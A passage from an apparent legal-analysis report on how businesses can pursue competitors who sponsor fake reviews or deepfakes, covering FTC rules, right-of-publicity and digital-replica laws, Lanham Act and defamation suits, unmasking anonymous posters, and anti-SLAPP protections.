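The FTC's staff guidance confirms that the review rule gives the victim of an attack no right to sue. The victim has to persuade the agency to investigate, or bring a private claim under another law. When the FTC chooses cases, it has good reason to prefer one like Premium Home Service, with more than 100,000 deceived customers and a named owner, to a complaint from one merchant about 20 reviews by strangers.

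The best way to reach a hidden sponsor under the rule is probably through the firm that carried out the attack. The staff guidance confirms that review brokers, advertising agencies and public relations firms can be liable. An investigator who obtained a broker's order book could identify many sponsors at once, including any who had ordered attacks. Ordinary consumers are not liable under the rule for the reviews they write, even if they are paid for a five-star review, so the threat of a penalty gives them no reason to identify who paid them.

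Enforcement is harder when the sponsor itself is abroad. Premium Home Service used call-centre staff in the Philippines and reviewer accounts that appeared to come from several countries, but the company and its owner were in Illinois, where a court could reach them. If a foreign merchant hired a foreign broker to attack an American seller, the FTC might win a judgment but be unable to collect it.

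The British duty on platforms is useful because a regulator can enforce it without knowing who paid for a fake review. If a platform removes a fake one-star review after two days instead of two months, the victim loses fewer sales and the sponsor gets less for its money. But the platform still has to recognise the review as fake, and the sponsor can order another.

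## Faked voices and faces, and the right of publicity

Outside China, no proven case has come to light of a firm using a cloned voice or faked video of a competitor's executive, owner or endorser. The closest reported case concerns a venue owner, and the only account comes from a public relations firm that advised the owner.

According to Red Banyan's *AI Deepfake Used to Damage Business Owner Reputation*, unknown people cloned a business owner's voice and used it in 911 calls reporting false emergencies at competing venues nearby. As with a five-star bomb, this made the victim appear to be the one cheating. They posted edited clips of the calls on social media as a "warning" to the community and took the story to a music outlet, which published allegations against the owner.

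Red Banyan doesn't name the owner, the city or the outlet, or give a date, so nobody else can check the story. The firm lists "AI assessments" among the evidence it used, but doesn't say how anyone established that the voice was cloned. It also doesn't accuse a competitor. A competitor might have gained from the smear, but a former partner with a grudge could also have been behind it, so a competitor's role is at best an inference.

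The sponsor of a deepfake is much easier to find when the deepfake appears in a company's own advertising. The influencer Molly Tranchin has sued the lingerie company EBY, alleging that it posted an altered, partly nude video of her in an ad campaign, according to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* Her claim concerns a false endorsement, not an attack on a competitor.

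WilmerHale (2020), a law firm, asked businesses to imagine a manipulated clip in which a well-known chief executive seems to disparage an ethnic group. Its real example was a hoax that involved no deepfake. People claimed to have fallen ill after eating turkey from a small company called Koch's Turkey Farms, which began a food-safety review before learning that every claim was false. The hoaxers wanted to stir up anger at the Koch brothers, wealthy political donors with no connection to the farm, though a competitor would have been an obvious suspect.

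There are several possible reasons why cases between competitors are scarce. A faked video of a chief executive is easier to rebut than a fake review, because the executive can deny it the same day, while the customer who supposedly wrote the review doesn't exist and can't contradict it. Some victims may also settle quietly or never find out who was responsible. Most deepfakes also have nothing to do with trade. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) puts the pornographic share of deepfake videos online at 98 percent.

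### How the right of publicity works

In the United States, the right of publicity comes mainly from state law and varies by state. Claimants generally have to show that someone used their identity without consent and, in many states, that the use had a commercial purpose.

The right of publicity belongs to individual people. A company has no face or voice of its own, though trademark law can protect its name and logo. Many states protect people whether or not they are famous, although a celebrity can more easily show what the use was worth. The holder can usually license the right, as an actor does when she appears in an advertisement, and some states let heirs inherit it.

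An advertiser can be liable for imitating a person even without using a photograph or recording of them. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, and the agency had a licence for the song. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California's statute did not help her, because the voice was another singer's. She could still sue under common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. The court held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

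The same court went further in *White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The robot did not have the face of Vanna White, the show's hostess, but viewers could tell whom it represented. The court allowed her common-law claim to go to trial and rejected Samsung's parody defence because the joke mainly served to sell video recorders.

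An AI clone is also an imitation, so both cases are useful precedents for people whose voices or faces have been faked. But the Midler rule protects famous voices, and few people would recognise the voice of the head of a kettle company. *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) is more helpful to him. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that the AI company Lovo had obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. A federal judge in New York allowed their claims to proceed under the state's civil rights law, which protects a person's voice, and under its consumer-protection law.

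The judge dismissed the actors' claim of false association under federal trademark law. He found that their voices were part of the service Lovo sold and did not identify its source, as a brand would. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, and did not rule on whether Lovo did what the actors alleged.

The commercial-purpose test is the hardest for the victim of a smear to meet. California's statute covers the use of someone's identity on products, or to advertise or sell them. New York's covers advertising and "purposes of trade". Making money from a publication does not by itself meet the test, since newspapers sell copies with photographs of people who never agreed to appear in them. State law and the First Amendment also leave room for news, comment and parody, though New York's courts have refused to treat largely invented stories as news.

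### A chief executive's faked confession

Suppose Arden and Birch both make kettles. Arden pays an agency for a deepfake of Birch's chief executive admitting that the company knows its kettles can catch fire. The agency posts the video through anonymous accounts and does not mention Arden. Birch loses 10,000 sales, each worth $10 in profit. Half of those sales go to Arden, which also makes $10 on each.

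Birch has lost $100,000 in profits, but it cannot sue over the use of its chief executive's face, because that right belongs to him unless he has transferred it. He can sue, but the lost profits are Birch's loss rather than his. California's statute lets a successful claimant recover the profits from the unauthorised use, so he could try to claim Arden's $50,000. He would first have to show that the video was used for advertising or selling.

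That is difficult, because the video does not mention Arden or offer anything for sale. It looks like a leaked recording about public safety, which is closer to news than to advertising. If the chief executive could prove that Arden had paid for the video to win customers, he would have a much better argument that it was a disguised advertisement. Who paid for the video therefore affects whether he has a claim at all, as well as whom he can sue.

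A fake endorsement avoids this problem. Suppose Arden instead runs an advertisement in which a deepfake of Birch's chief executive says he uses an Arden kettle at home. The advertisement uses his face to sell a product and names the company that benefits. He can also claim false association, which covers misleading people about whether someone is connected with a product or approves of it. Birch might have the same claim if buyers would think it had approved Arden's kettles. Both would have only a weak false-association claim over the faked confession, since nobody watching it would think the chief executive was recommending Arden.

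Defamation law covers most of what the right of publicity misses, because it does not require a commercial purpose. A faked video in which a chief executive confesses to selling a dangerous product would damage almost anyone's reputation. If a court considers him a public figure, he must also prove that whoever published the video knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is usually hard to prove, but someone who orders a fake confession knows it is fake. A viewer who shares the video in good faith may not be liable.

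Birch can bring its own claim for commercial defamation over what the video implies about its kettles, though it will usually have to prove specific financial losses. It may also be able to sue for false advertising if it can show that the video was promotion for Arden.

| Claim | Who sues | Anonymous faked confession | Fake endorsement in Arden's advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity, with a commercial-purpose test | Chief executive | Doubtful unless he can prove that Arden paid | Strong |
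| False association | Chief executive, possibly Birch | Weak | Strong if buyers would believe it |
| Defamation | Chief executive | Strong | Possible if it makes him look disloyal |
| Commercial defamation | Birch | Strong if it can prove its losses | Weak |

All of these claims need a defendant. The chief executive can prove that he never said the words, perhaps by showing where he was at the time, but that doesn't show who made the video. The FTC's impersonation rule adds little unless whoever posted the video posed as Birch.

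The right of publicity also doesn't cover a smear that features no identifiable person. WilmerHale's other hypothetical was a faked video of a newly launched self-driving car in a fiery accident. If nobody could be identified in it, the carmaker would have to rely on commercial defamation or false advertising claims for any lost sales.

### Laws against digital replicas

Several newer laws and bills cover digital replicas, realistic computer-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Some of them cover even replicas with no commercial purpose, which is the most important change for someone in the chief executive's position.

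| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Is a commercial purpose necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | In force | Living people | Yes |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Everyone | Not for publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness |
| Federal NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked on the Senate floor in September | Everyone | No |
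| Danish deepfake bill | Introduced in October | Everyone | No |

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act covers both real and simulated voices. A person can be liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness knowing the use was unauthorised, even outside advertising, so the Act fits the faked confession much better than New York's older statute does. It also covers tools whose main purpose is to imitate particular people without permission, and it exempts uses that the First Amendment protects.

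The Act was written with musicians in mind. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under an exclusive contract with it, but a chief executive's employer has no similar right, so Birch would still have to leave this claim to its chief executive.

New York has added narrower protections. One statute protects dead performers against certain digital replicas. Another, which took effect in June 2026 according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. It covers invented people, so it would apply to a made-up customer in an advertisement but not to a deepfake of Birch's chief executive.

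The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right to control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas, and both individuals and companies could be liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, as the lawyer Donaldson (2026) explains. The bill would also require platforms to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

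The removal duty matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection does not cover intellectual property claims, and the bill defines the new right as intellectual property. The chief executive could therefore get the video taken down without first finding out who had paid for it. It is less clear how the new right would fit with existing state laws.

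The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

Denmark's proposal has also taken longer than planned. An earlier draft would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026), but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October. She hopes it will take effect around the turn of the year if parliament approves it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

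The bill would ban people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. It would also protect artists against imitations of their performances. Stampe's examples come from politics. Someone turned a photograph of her into a video in which she appeared to speak, and the politician Karsten Hønge has appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). But the protection is general, so it would also cover a company's chief executive.

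The earlier Danish draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act to get illegal imitations removed, and it protected people for 50 years after their death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Communia (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reported that the European Commission had found a possible loophole. The draft protected people only if viewers were likely to mistake the imitation for the real person, but EU law requires certain deepfakes to carry a label. A properly labelled deepfake might therefore confuse nobody and escape the Danish rule. This matters less for the faked confession, because Arden's agency wants viewers to believe the video and so is unlikely to label it clearly. A label that appears only in the last second, or that disappears when someone copies the clip, would be a harder case.

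None of these measures solves the problem of finding the sponsor. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that identifying the makers of deepfakes is extremely difficult and usually not worthwhile, because most could not pay damages. The second point applies less to attacks between firms, since a competitor that can afford an agency may well be able to pay damages. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would instead make AI companies liable for tools that lack basic safeguards, including ways to trace who made a deepfake, though their proposal focuses on sexual deepfakes. A traceable video could still help Birch, but the trace might lead only to the agency's account.

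### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the NO FAKES Act. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) argues that the act would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The worry about censorship is reasonable, because a platform that risks liability for leaving a video up, but not for removing it, has reason to remove anything doubtful. That could include parody, or a news report that shows a deepfake to expose it.

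Some senators who let the bill through committee also had doubts. Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations it would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

The sponsors reply that people need control over their own identity. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Blackburn argued that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice or likeness. The Office of Congresswoman María Elvira Salazar (2026), who leads the effort in the House, said the bill protects Americans from unauthorised replicas while preserving free speech. Earlier versions of the bill exempted news, commentary, satire and parody.

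Those exemptions address well the fear that a court will punish a satirist. They do less to address the fear of hasty removals, because a platform's staff or software may have to judge a video within hours, without hearing from its maker.

Denmark's bill exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that real satire will be hard to separate from satire used as an excuse, and Denmark leaves the hard cases to its courts. The agency that made the Birch video might call it social criticism, but a false confession about kettles that catch fire looks like the kind of misinformation the exemption doesn't cover.

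Firms could also abuse a removal procedure. If Birch's chief executive had admitted to a safety defect in a leaked recording, he could report the recording as a deepfake, and a cautious platform might take it down. Arden could try to get an honest Birch commercial removed by posing as the actor in it and complaining that she had never agreed to appear. Attackers have already used false copyright and trademark complaints this way, and a platform would find it harder to check whether a voice is real than to look up a trademark in a register.

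## Suing a rival in United States courts

A firm that suspects a competitor of attacking it can sue without waiting for a regulator, but it may not know whom to sue. Agape Hospice & Palliative Care, a small Los Angeles hospice company, had this problem in July 2024, when it believed that a competitor had hired bots to post negative reviews on its Google page. It sued "Does 1 through 1000", according to Bloomberg Law's *Negative Online Bot Reviews Push on the Edges of Defamation Law* (2024). American courts use the name Doe for a defendant whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify. Agape's lawyer, William DeClercq, said he meant "bot" loosely and that people might have posted the reviews.

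DeClercq had first sued in 2023, naming Google, over a wave of one-star reviews. That case ended soon afterwards because the reviews had subsided. He suspects that Google tightened its moderation after receiving legal notice. Two- and three-star reviews followed, which he sees as an attempt to get around Google's filters. He may be right, though families with real complaints also leave two- and three-star reviews.

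### Unmasking the posters

Suing unnamed defendants lets a plaintiff ask for subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. Agape would start with Google, which may hold each reviewer's email address and internet addresses. An internet address usually identifies only a provider, so Agape would then have to ask that provider for the subscriber's name. If the subscriber were a review broker, Agape would also need the broker's messages and payment records. Erik Syverson, a lawyer who helped develop this kind of suit, told Bloomberg Law that tracing bots to whoever instructs them adds "a whole additional layer of subpoenas".

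The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so a platform or a poster can ask a judge to block the subpoena. State courts have developed several tests for these requests, and three of the best known are below.

| Test | What the plaintiff has to do | Does the judge also weigh the poster's right to anonymity? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001) | Try to notify the poster, quote the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of the claim | Yes, against the strength of the case and the need for the name |
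| *Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005) | Try to notify the poster, and produce enough evidence to reach trial on every element within the plaintiff's control | No |
| *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (California, 2008) | Try to notify the poster, and produce evidence for each element of libel | No |

None of these tests requires the plaintiff to show who was responsible for the post. A Californian company such as Agape therefore needs evidence that a review is false and damaging, but doesn't yet have to link it to a competitor.

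DeClercq says he is certain that customers didn't write the reviews, because the usernames don't match Agape's client list. That is weak evidence by itself, since people use nicknames online and a patient's daughter may have a different surname. His better evidence is a review complaining about a rude security guard, because Agape works in its clients' homes and has none. But a mistake in one review is little evidence that the others are fake, and some of those reviewers may be real.

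Some of the posts may also have come from abroad, judging by internet addresses that DeClercq found during the first suit. Barry McDonald, a law professor at Pepperdine University, told Bloomberg Law that serving a subpoena overseas is "almost impossible". Agape could still get Google's records in California, but it might be unable to trace the posts any further.

Agape, a hospice, sued for defamation and breach of California's unfair competition law, according to Law360's *Hospice files defamation suit against anonymous Google reviewers* (2024). A competitor's role in the reviews is only an allegation.

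Tracing a post may identify the building it came from but not the person who posted it. In *Wilson v. AdvisorLaw LLC* (2018), a lawyer sued over a review on the website Ripoff Report. The reviewer, "Patrick Erickson", said he had paid the lawyer more than $15,000 before learning that the lawyer had lied about his expertise. Forensic evidence indicated that the review came from one defendant's home, but the two sides disagreed about who had posted it.

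### False advertising under the Lanham Act

A plaintiff who has identified the defendant usually sues under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal law on trademarks and false advertising. According to the statutory text in *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter* (2019), the section covers anyone who misrepresents the qualities of their own or another person's goods in "commercial advertising or promotion". A firm can therefore violate it by falsely praising itself or falsely attacking a competitor.

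According to Hasskamp (2026), in *Can You Sue for False Advertising Over Fake Reviews*, the plaintiff must prove that the statement is advertising and that it is false or misleading in a way that would matter to buyers. The plaintiff must also prove that the statement reached the market and hurt the plaintiff's business.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court settled who may sue. Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges. Static Control made parts for companies that refurbished those cartridges, and it accused Lexmark of telling them that using its parts was illegal. The two firms didn't compete directly, but the Court let Static Control sue because it alleged that the false statements had hurt its sales and reputation. Shoppers who fall for a fake review can't sue under this rule, because their loss isn't commercial.

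Almost any competitor can sue over fake five-star reviews, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Lanham Act Tackles Fake Reviews*, but a firm has the strongest case when the defendant disparaged that firm's own product. The earlier example of a market with ten sellers shows why. An attack takes 200 sales from its victim. If one seller instead buys praise that takes 100 sales from the other nine, each of them loses about 11, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary dip in sales.

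### When a fake review counts as advertising

A review written in a customer's name doesn't look like an advertisement, so defendants often argue that the Lanham Act doesn't cover it. Many courts apply the test from *Gordon & Breach*, which requires that the statement be commercial speech, be meant to get customers to buy the defendant's goods, and reach enough of the relevant buyers.

Fake complaints met that test in *Romeo & Juliette Laser Hair Removal, Inc. v. Assara I LLC* (2016), one of the few cases in which a court found that a competitor had posed as unhappy customers. Starting in 2006, anonymous users of Yelp and other consumer sites claimed to have tried Romeo & Juliette's laser hair removal and criticised it. According to Rebecca Tushnet (2016), a Harvard law professor who blogs about false advertising, the posts came from Assara, which sold the same service, and from people involved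 with it. The court held Assara and one man liable on five counts and ordered an injunction, but cleared two other defendants. Romeo & Juliette had sued in January 2008, and the judge, Cote (2016), described "eight years of contentious litigation".

The lawyer in the Ripoff Report case also lost because he had no evidence that the statement reached a significant number of actual or potential customers, as the law requires, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Where ethics and advertising collide*. He said he was struggling to get new clients, but he couldn't link that to the review. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. The requirement makes sense for advertising, but it helps an attacker who needs only one believable accusation. Reach should be easier to prove for a review on a busy product page, because the platform can report how many shoppers opened the page.

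Courts have also disagreed about fake praise. One judge rejected a wine-rack seller's claim over positive reviews that a competitor had allegedly invented, because the judge found their content to be only puffery, which is praise too vague for a buyer to rely on (Tushnet, 2018, *Court considers fake reviews not deceptive if they're just puffery*). This reasoning misses the main deception. "Great product" is an opinion, but readers also assume that a customer wrote it.

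After a trial in another case, a judge held the supplement company NatureWise liable under the Lanham Act for manipulating Amazon reviews of its own products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court holds Lanham Act defendant liable for manipulated product reviews*. Its employees had voted favourable reviews up and unfavourable ones down. The plaintiff, a competitor, didn't have to show that NatureWise had said anything about the plaintiff's products.

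Firms can also attack rivals through rankings. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), the supplement maker Ariix alleged that its competitor Usana had secretly paid a supposedly independent guide's author to inflate Usana's scores. A federal appeals court found it plausible that the guide was commercial speech and that its claim to be independent was a false statement of fact. Hasskamp, whose firm represented Ariix, notes that the court did not hold every paid or biased review illegal. According to a *Memorandum and Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, supplement makers in a separate case accused competitors of running review sites that always ranked the competitors' own products first.

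Firms that attack rivals through experts may be harder to sue. KetoNatural, which makes grain-free pet food, accused its competitor Hill's of conspiring with veterinarians and non-profit organisations to link grain-free food to heart disease in dogs. In *KetoNatural Pet Foods Inc v Hills Pet Nutrition Inc* (July 2026), an opinion written by Tymkovich, the appeals court told judges to take a "holistic" view of what counts as commercial speech, according to IP Update's *Lanham Act vs. First Amendment* (2026). The court treated disparagement by Hill's as commercial speech, but not the statements of the veterinarians and non-profits. This distinction protects scientists who happen to agree with a company, but a company could exploit it by secretly paying experts.

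In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois extended the idea of advertising to links that perhaps nobody reads. Montway and SGT, which arrange car transport, allege that their competitor Nexus placed links to their websites on spam pages, under text such as "online casino" and "illegal drug distribution", to make Google trust the websites less. The judge compared this to negative advertising and let the main federal claims proceed. Tushnet (2026), in *Court allows TM and false advertising claims against "toxic backlink" SEO disparagement*, objects that the alleged harm is "purely algorithmic", since it doesn't depend on any customer seeing the links. This is a good objection, because false advertising law is about misleading buyers. If higher courts accept the judge's view, it could also help firms whose competitors plant false pages for AI assistants to find.

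### Defamation and trade libel

A plaintiff can also sue under state law for defamation, as Agape did, or for trade libel if the rival attacked its goods. Both claims require a false statement of fact, but most negative reviews consist largely of opinion.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law that Agape's claim is strong because each reviewer claims to have been a customer. If that is a lie, the review contains a false statement of fact, even if the rest is opinion, such as one reviewer's description of Agape as "emotionless and cruel".

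Agape would find it much harder to win a case against someone who criticised it openly. In June 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed *Farina v. Omari*, in which one cosmetic-surgery consultant sued another over statements on Instagram. The judge treated a claim that the plaintiff "scams a lot of people" as opinion, partly because viewers expect opinions from influencers on Instagram.

Trade libel plaintiffs must also prove "special damages", meaning a specific financial loss that the statement caused, and this requirement defeats many of them. The fashion retailer Shein accused its competitor Temu of telling paid influencers to disparage Shein's clothes. The judge applied Massachusetts law, which also requires a false statement about the plaintiff's products, made knowingly or recklessly, when financial harm was intended or foreseeable. In January 2026 he dismissed the trade libel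 claim because Shein had not alleged that it lost sales, according to Tushnet (2026), in *Temu's "cheaper and way better quality than Shein" claims were potentially falsifiable*.

A merchant can seldom name the shoppers who read a false review and left, so the law lets a plaintiff compare its sales before and after a widely published statement, as long as it shows that nothing else caused the fall. Suppose a kettle maker sells 1,000 kettles in March and 800 in April, after 20 false reviews appeared. If a competitor cut its prices on 1 April, or if kettle sales always fall in spring, the maker can't yet attribute the 200 lost sales to the reviews. Sales of similar kettles that received no fake reviews would be useful evidence, but the platform or the competitors hold those figures.

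Some plaintiffs can instead claim the money they spent responding as their loss. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let the advertising-technology company DoubleVerify pursue a disparagement claim against Adalytics, a competitor that had published a critical report under its own name. The judge accepted that DoubleVerify's spending to counter the report was a sufficient loss at that stage. A merchant with invoices for investigating fake reviews might try the same argument.

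The Lanham Act makes this only slightly easier for the plaintiff. Tushnet's *Damages requirement trips up another false advertising case with sophisticated customers* describes a case about laboratory equipment in which the court was willing to presume that a literally false advertisement deceived buyers if the plaintiff wanted an injunction, but not if it wanted only money.

### Platforms, hired posters and sponsors

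Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects Google from lawsuits over fake reviews, because courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts. Plaintiffs may still be tempted to sue Google because it has more money than most review brokers and is much easier to find. Section 230 does not protect anyone who helped create a post, including a competitor who wrote a fake review.

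A plaintiff might argue that Google had promised to keep fakes out. A man who downloaded a fraudulent investment app from Google's store made this argument in *Hemry v. Google*. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google's general statements about safety checks were not specific promises, and that section 230 barred the man's claim that Google had vetted the app carelessly. Section 230 doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding Google's records as evidence, which may be more useful than a claim against Google.

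A sponsor that ordered the posts but didn't write them is harder to sue. The most direct approach is to argue that the posters acted as the sponsor's agents. Shein made this argument against Temu, alleging that Temu gave influencers written guidelines with suggested captions, including the claim that Temu's clothes were "cheaper and way better quality" than Shein's. At the first stage of the case, the judge let the false advertising claim proceed on the theory that the influencers spoke for Temu. Nobody disputed that posts by paid influencers count as advertising.

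Shein also relied on contributory liability, which covers someone who knowingly induces or materially contributes to another person's false advertising. Courts disagree about whether the Lanham Act allows such claims. A federal appeals court accepted the theory in 2015, according to Kelley Drye's *Contributory False Advertising Liability Is Officially a Thing in the Eleventh Circuit*. The judge in Shein's case found that decision persuasive, MLex reports. A court in the Midwest refused to recognise such claims in a dispute between Telebrands and My Pillow, as Tushnet (2019) notes in *Court rejects contributory false advertising under Lanham Act*. Another court declined to recognise one against an organisation that certified hearing-aid dealers, according to the National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Court Won't Hear Lanham Act Claim Against Tinnitus Treatment Certifier*.

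The latest refusal to recognise contributory liability for false advertising came on 29 September 2026, in a case about extended car warranties. CarShield alleged that a competitor, Pelican, had phoned CarShield's customers and falsely told them that repair shops no longer accepted their CarShield plans. It also sued Mepco, which financed Pelican's policies. *Court refuses to recognize Lanham Act false advertising contributory liability* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Missouri dismissed the claims against Mepco. The judge's only reason for rejecting contributory liability was that most appeals courts had not recognised it. Tushnet has long pointed out that courts accept contributory liability for trademark infringement under the same statutory language, and she has the better argument.

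The judge also found that Pelican was not Mepco's agent, because Mepco had no right to control Pelican's marketing. Even if Mepco had known about the false calls, that would not have been enough. A sponsor who orders 20 one-star reviews is much more involved than a lender like Mepco and could probably be liable as the posters' employer or principal. The missing theory matters more when a company supplies money or accounts and suspects what they are for, but gives no instructions.

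### Meowant v. PetPivot

A victim may know little about who sponsored the posts even after finding them, as a dispute over cat litter boxes shows. On 16 January 2026, Shenzhen Zhihuida Technology, the Chinese company behind the Meowant brand of self-cleaning litter box, and its American retailer sued PetPivot in a federal court in eastern Texas. Both brands sell through TikTok Shop, the video app's marketplace. Shenzhen Zhihuida Technology's *Original Complaint* (2026) accuses PetPivot of using two TikTok accounts, fluffyfinds and coltomn, to publish fake reviews.

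In one video, the speaker complained that his "other two" litter boxes had no pre-cleaning cycle, so he had to wipe up the mess with paper towels. Meowant replied that its box has this function, called "Shake Mode", which any user can start with one tap in the app. In the other video, the speaker said he had paid $300 for a box that became "super disgusting". Meowant said it had never charged that price and that the creators had faked the pictures of a dirty box. According to FindLaw, the price in Meowant's store is more than $600.

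Much of the case depended on the phrase "on information and belief", which lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

| Allegation | How Meowant put it |
|---|---|
| The videos linked to PetPivot's shop | Stated as fact |
| The criticisms were false or misleading | Stated as fact |
| Meowant's sales fell noticeably | Stated as fact, without figures |
| Two named men ran the fluffyfinds account | On information and belief |
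| PetPivot engaged the creators and instructed them | On information and belief |
| The creators deliberately switched off the cleaning function | On information and belief |

Meowant did not know who ran coltomn and sued that person as a Doe.

The links to PetPivot's shop are the best evidence of a connection. Kelley Drye's *Cat Fight Ends Up in Court* says it isn't clear why Meowant thought PetPivot had directed the videos, but that the links make some connection likely. The links also make it much easier to argue that the videos were advertising than that Agape's reviews were, since those reviews promoted nobody. But TikTok Shop pays creators a commission when viewers buy through their links, so a creator can profit from disparaging one brand and recommending another without instructions from either. A contract or a message from PetPivot would have shown whether it directed the videos.

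The evidence that the statements were false also had gaps. The words Meowant quoted don't name its product, although the pictures may have identified it. A user who never noticed Shake Mode would have the same mess to clean up as one who switched it off on purpose. The $300 figure, if wrong, is the clearest false statement of fact, but it makes the box sound cheaper than it was, so it can hardly have driven buyers away.

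Meowant made five claims, including false advertising, defamation and interference with its business. The parties settled on 15 May 2026, four months after the suit began, so PetPivot's role remains an allegation. The accused creators were real people with TikTok accounts, and none of Meowant's difficulties came from AI. Invented reviewers would have given Meowant more evidence that the videos were fake, but it would have been just as hard to prove that PetPivot had ordered them.

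### What a suit can achieve

An injunction is often the most useful remedy because a court can grant it while the attack is still going on. Under the Lanham Act, if a plaintiff shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the false advertising is causing irreparable harm, as Hasskamp explains. The defendant can rebut this presumption. A court can also award damages and, in some cases, the defendant's profits. Unlike an FTC penalty, this money goes to the victim.

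The cost of suing may deter a small merchant. In the earlier example, 20 fake reviews cost the victim $2,000 in profit. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, five hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as the victim could hope to recover for its losses. The winner can claim its legal fees only in "exceptional" cases. Suing makes more sense for a large company, or when the attack won't stop.

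Collecting from a foreign defendant is difficult, but an injunction can still help if the defendant sells through American platforms. KHN Solutions, an American maker of breath-alcohol testers, won a permanent injunction against a network of sellers and manufacturers based in China, according to Tactical Law Group's *Federal court issues permanent injunction protecting US brand from unfair foreign competition*. The court found that the defendants had used fake reviews and fraudulent certifications to divert sales from KHN.

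A lawsuit can also expose the plaintiff's own misconduct. The Texas company StoneCoat accused a competitor, ProCal, of false advertising, but gave too few details. ProCal responded with evidence of a scheme involving fake complaints and a Facebook page set up in a rival's name, according to Tushnet (2019), in *Creating a Facebook page for a rival and leaving fake reviews*. Tushnet warns that a firm considering a suit should first make sure its own conduct is in order.

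### Suits against honest critics

A company can use these claims against people who are telling the truth. Some of Agape's 1,000 Does could be relatives of patients who died in its care, and a subpoena would reveal their names before anyone had decided whether they lied. The unmasking tests give them some protection, but only if somebody contests the subpoena. Some platforms do this for their users, and Syverson says a platform's entry into the case is sometimes enough to make a plaintiff back down. McDonald says a business that publicly dismisses a real review as the work of bots could itself be liable for false advertising in California.

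Most states have anti-SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") laws, which let a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit that targets speech on a public issue. In California, the request generally pauses the collection of evidence, and the plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees, which helps reviewers who would win at trial but can't afford one.

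California and New Jersey exclude many statements businesses make to promote their sales from their anti-SLAPP laws, so a competitor who openly disparages a rival's products in an advertisement can't use those laws to get the suit dismissed. In *Farina v. Omari*, this exception did not apply because the judge had found that the Instagram statements weren't commercial speech. The defendant could therefore recover her legal fees, even though the plaintiffs described her as a competitor.

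This protection is more limited in federal court. State anti-SLAPP laws generally don't apply to federal claims, including those under the Lanham Act, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Texas's law doesn't apply in federal courts there at all. The TikTok creators in the Meowant case could not have used it even against the Texas defamation claim. Critics who can't use these laws have to rely on ordinary defences, which can take years. In October 2026 the publisher Elsevier defeated a suit dating from 2022, brought by an air-purifier company over a critical scientific article. The judge found no evidence that Elsevier knew the article was false or had serious doubts about it.

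Anti-SLAPP laws can also help a competitor who stays anonymous. A judge can apply the exception for commercial speech only if there is evidence that a business was speaking. A fake customer who contests the suit through a lawyer looks like a critic these laws protect, and the pause in collecting evidence can stop the victim from discovering that the customer is a competitor. California judges can allow limited requests for evidence during the pause if the plaintiff shows good cause. A review about a security guard who doesn't exist gives the victim a fair argument for good cause, but a sudden drop in its rating probably isn't enough by itself.

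## What platforms and advertisers do

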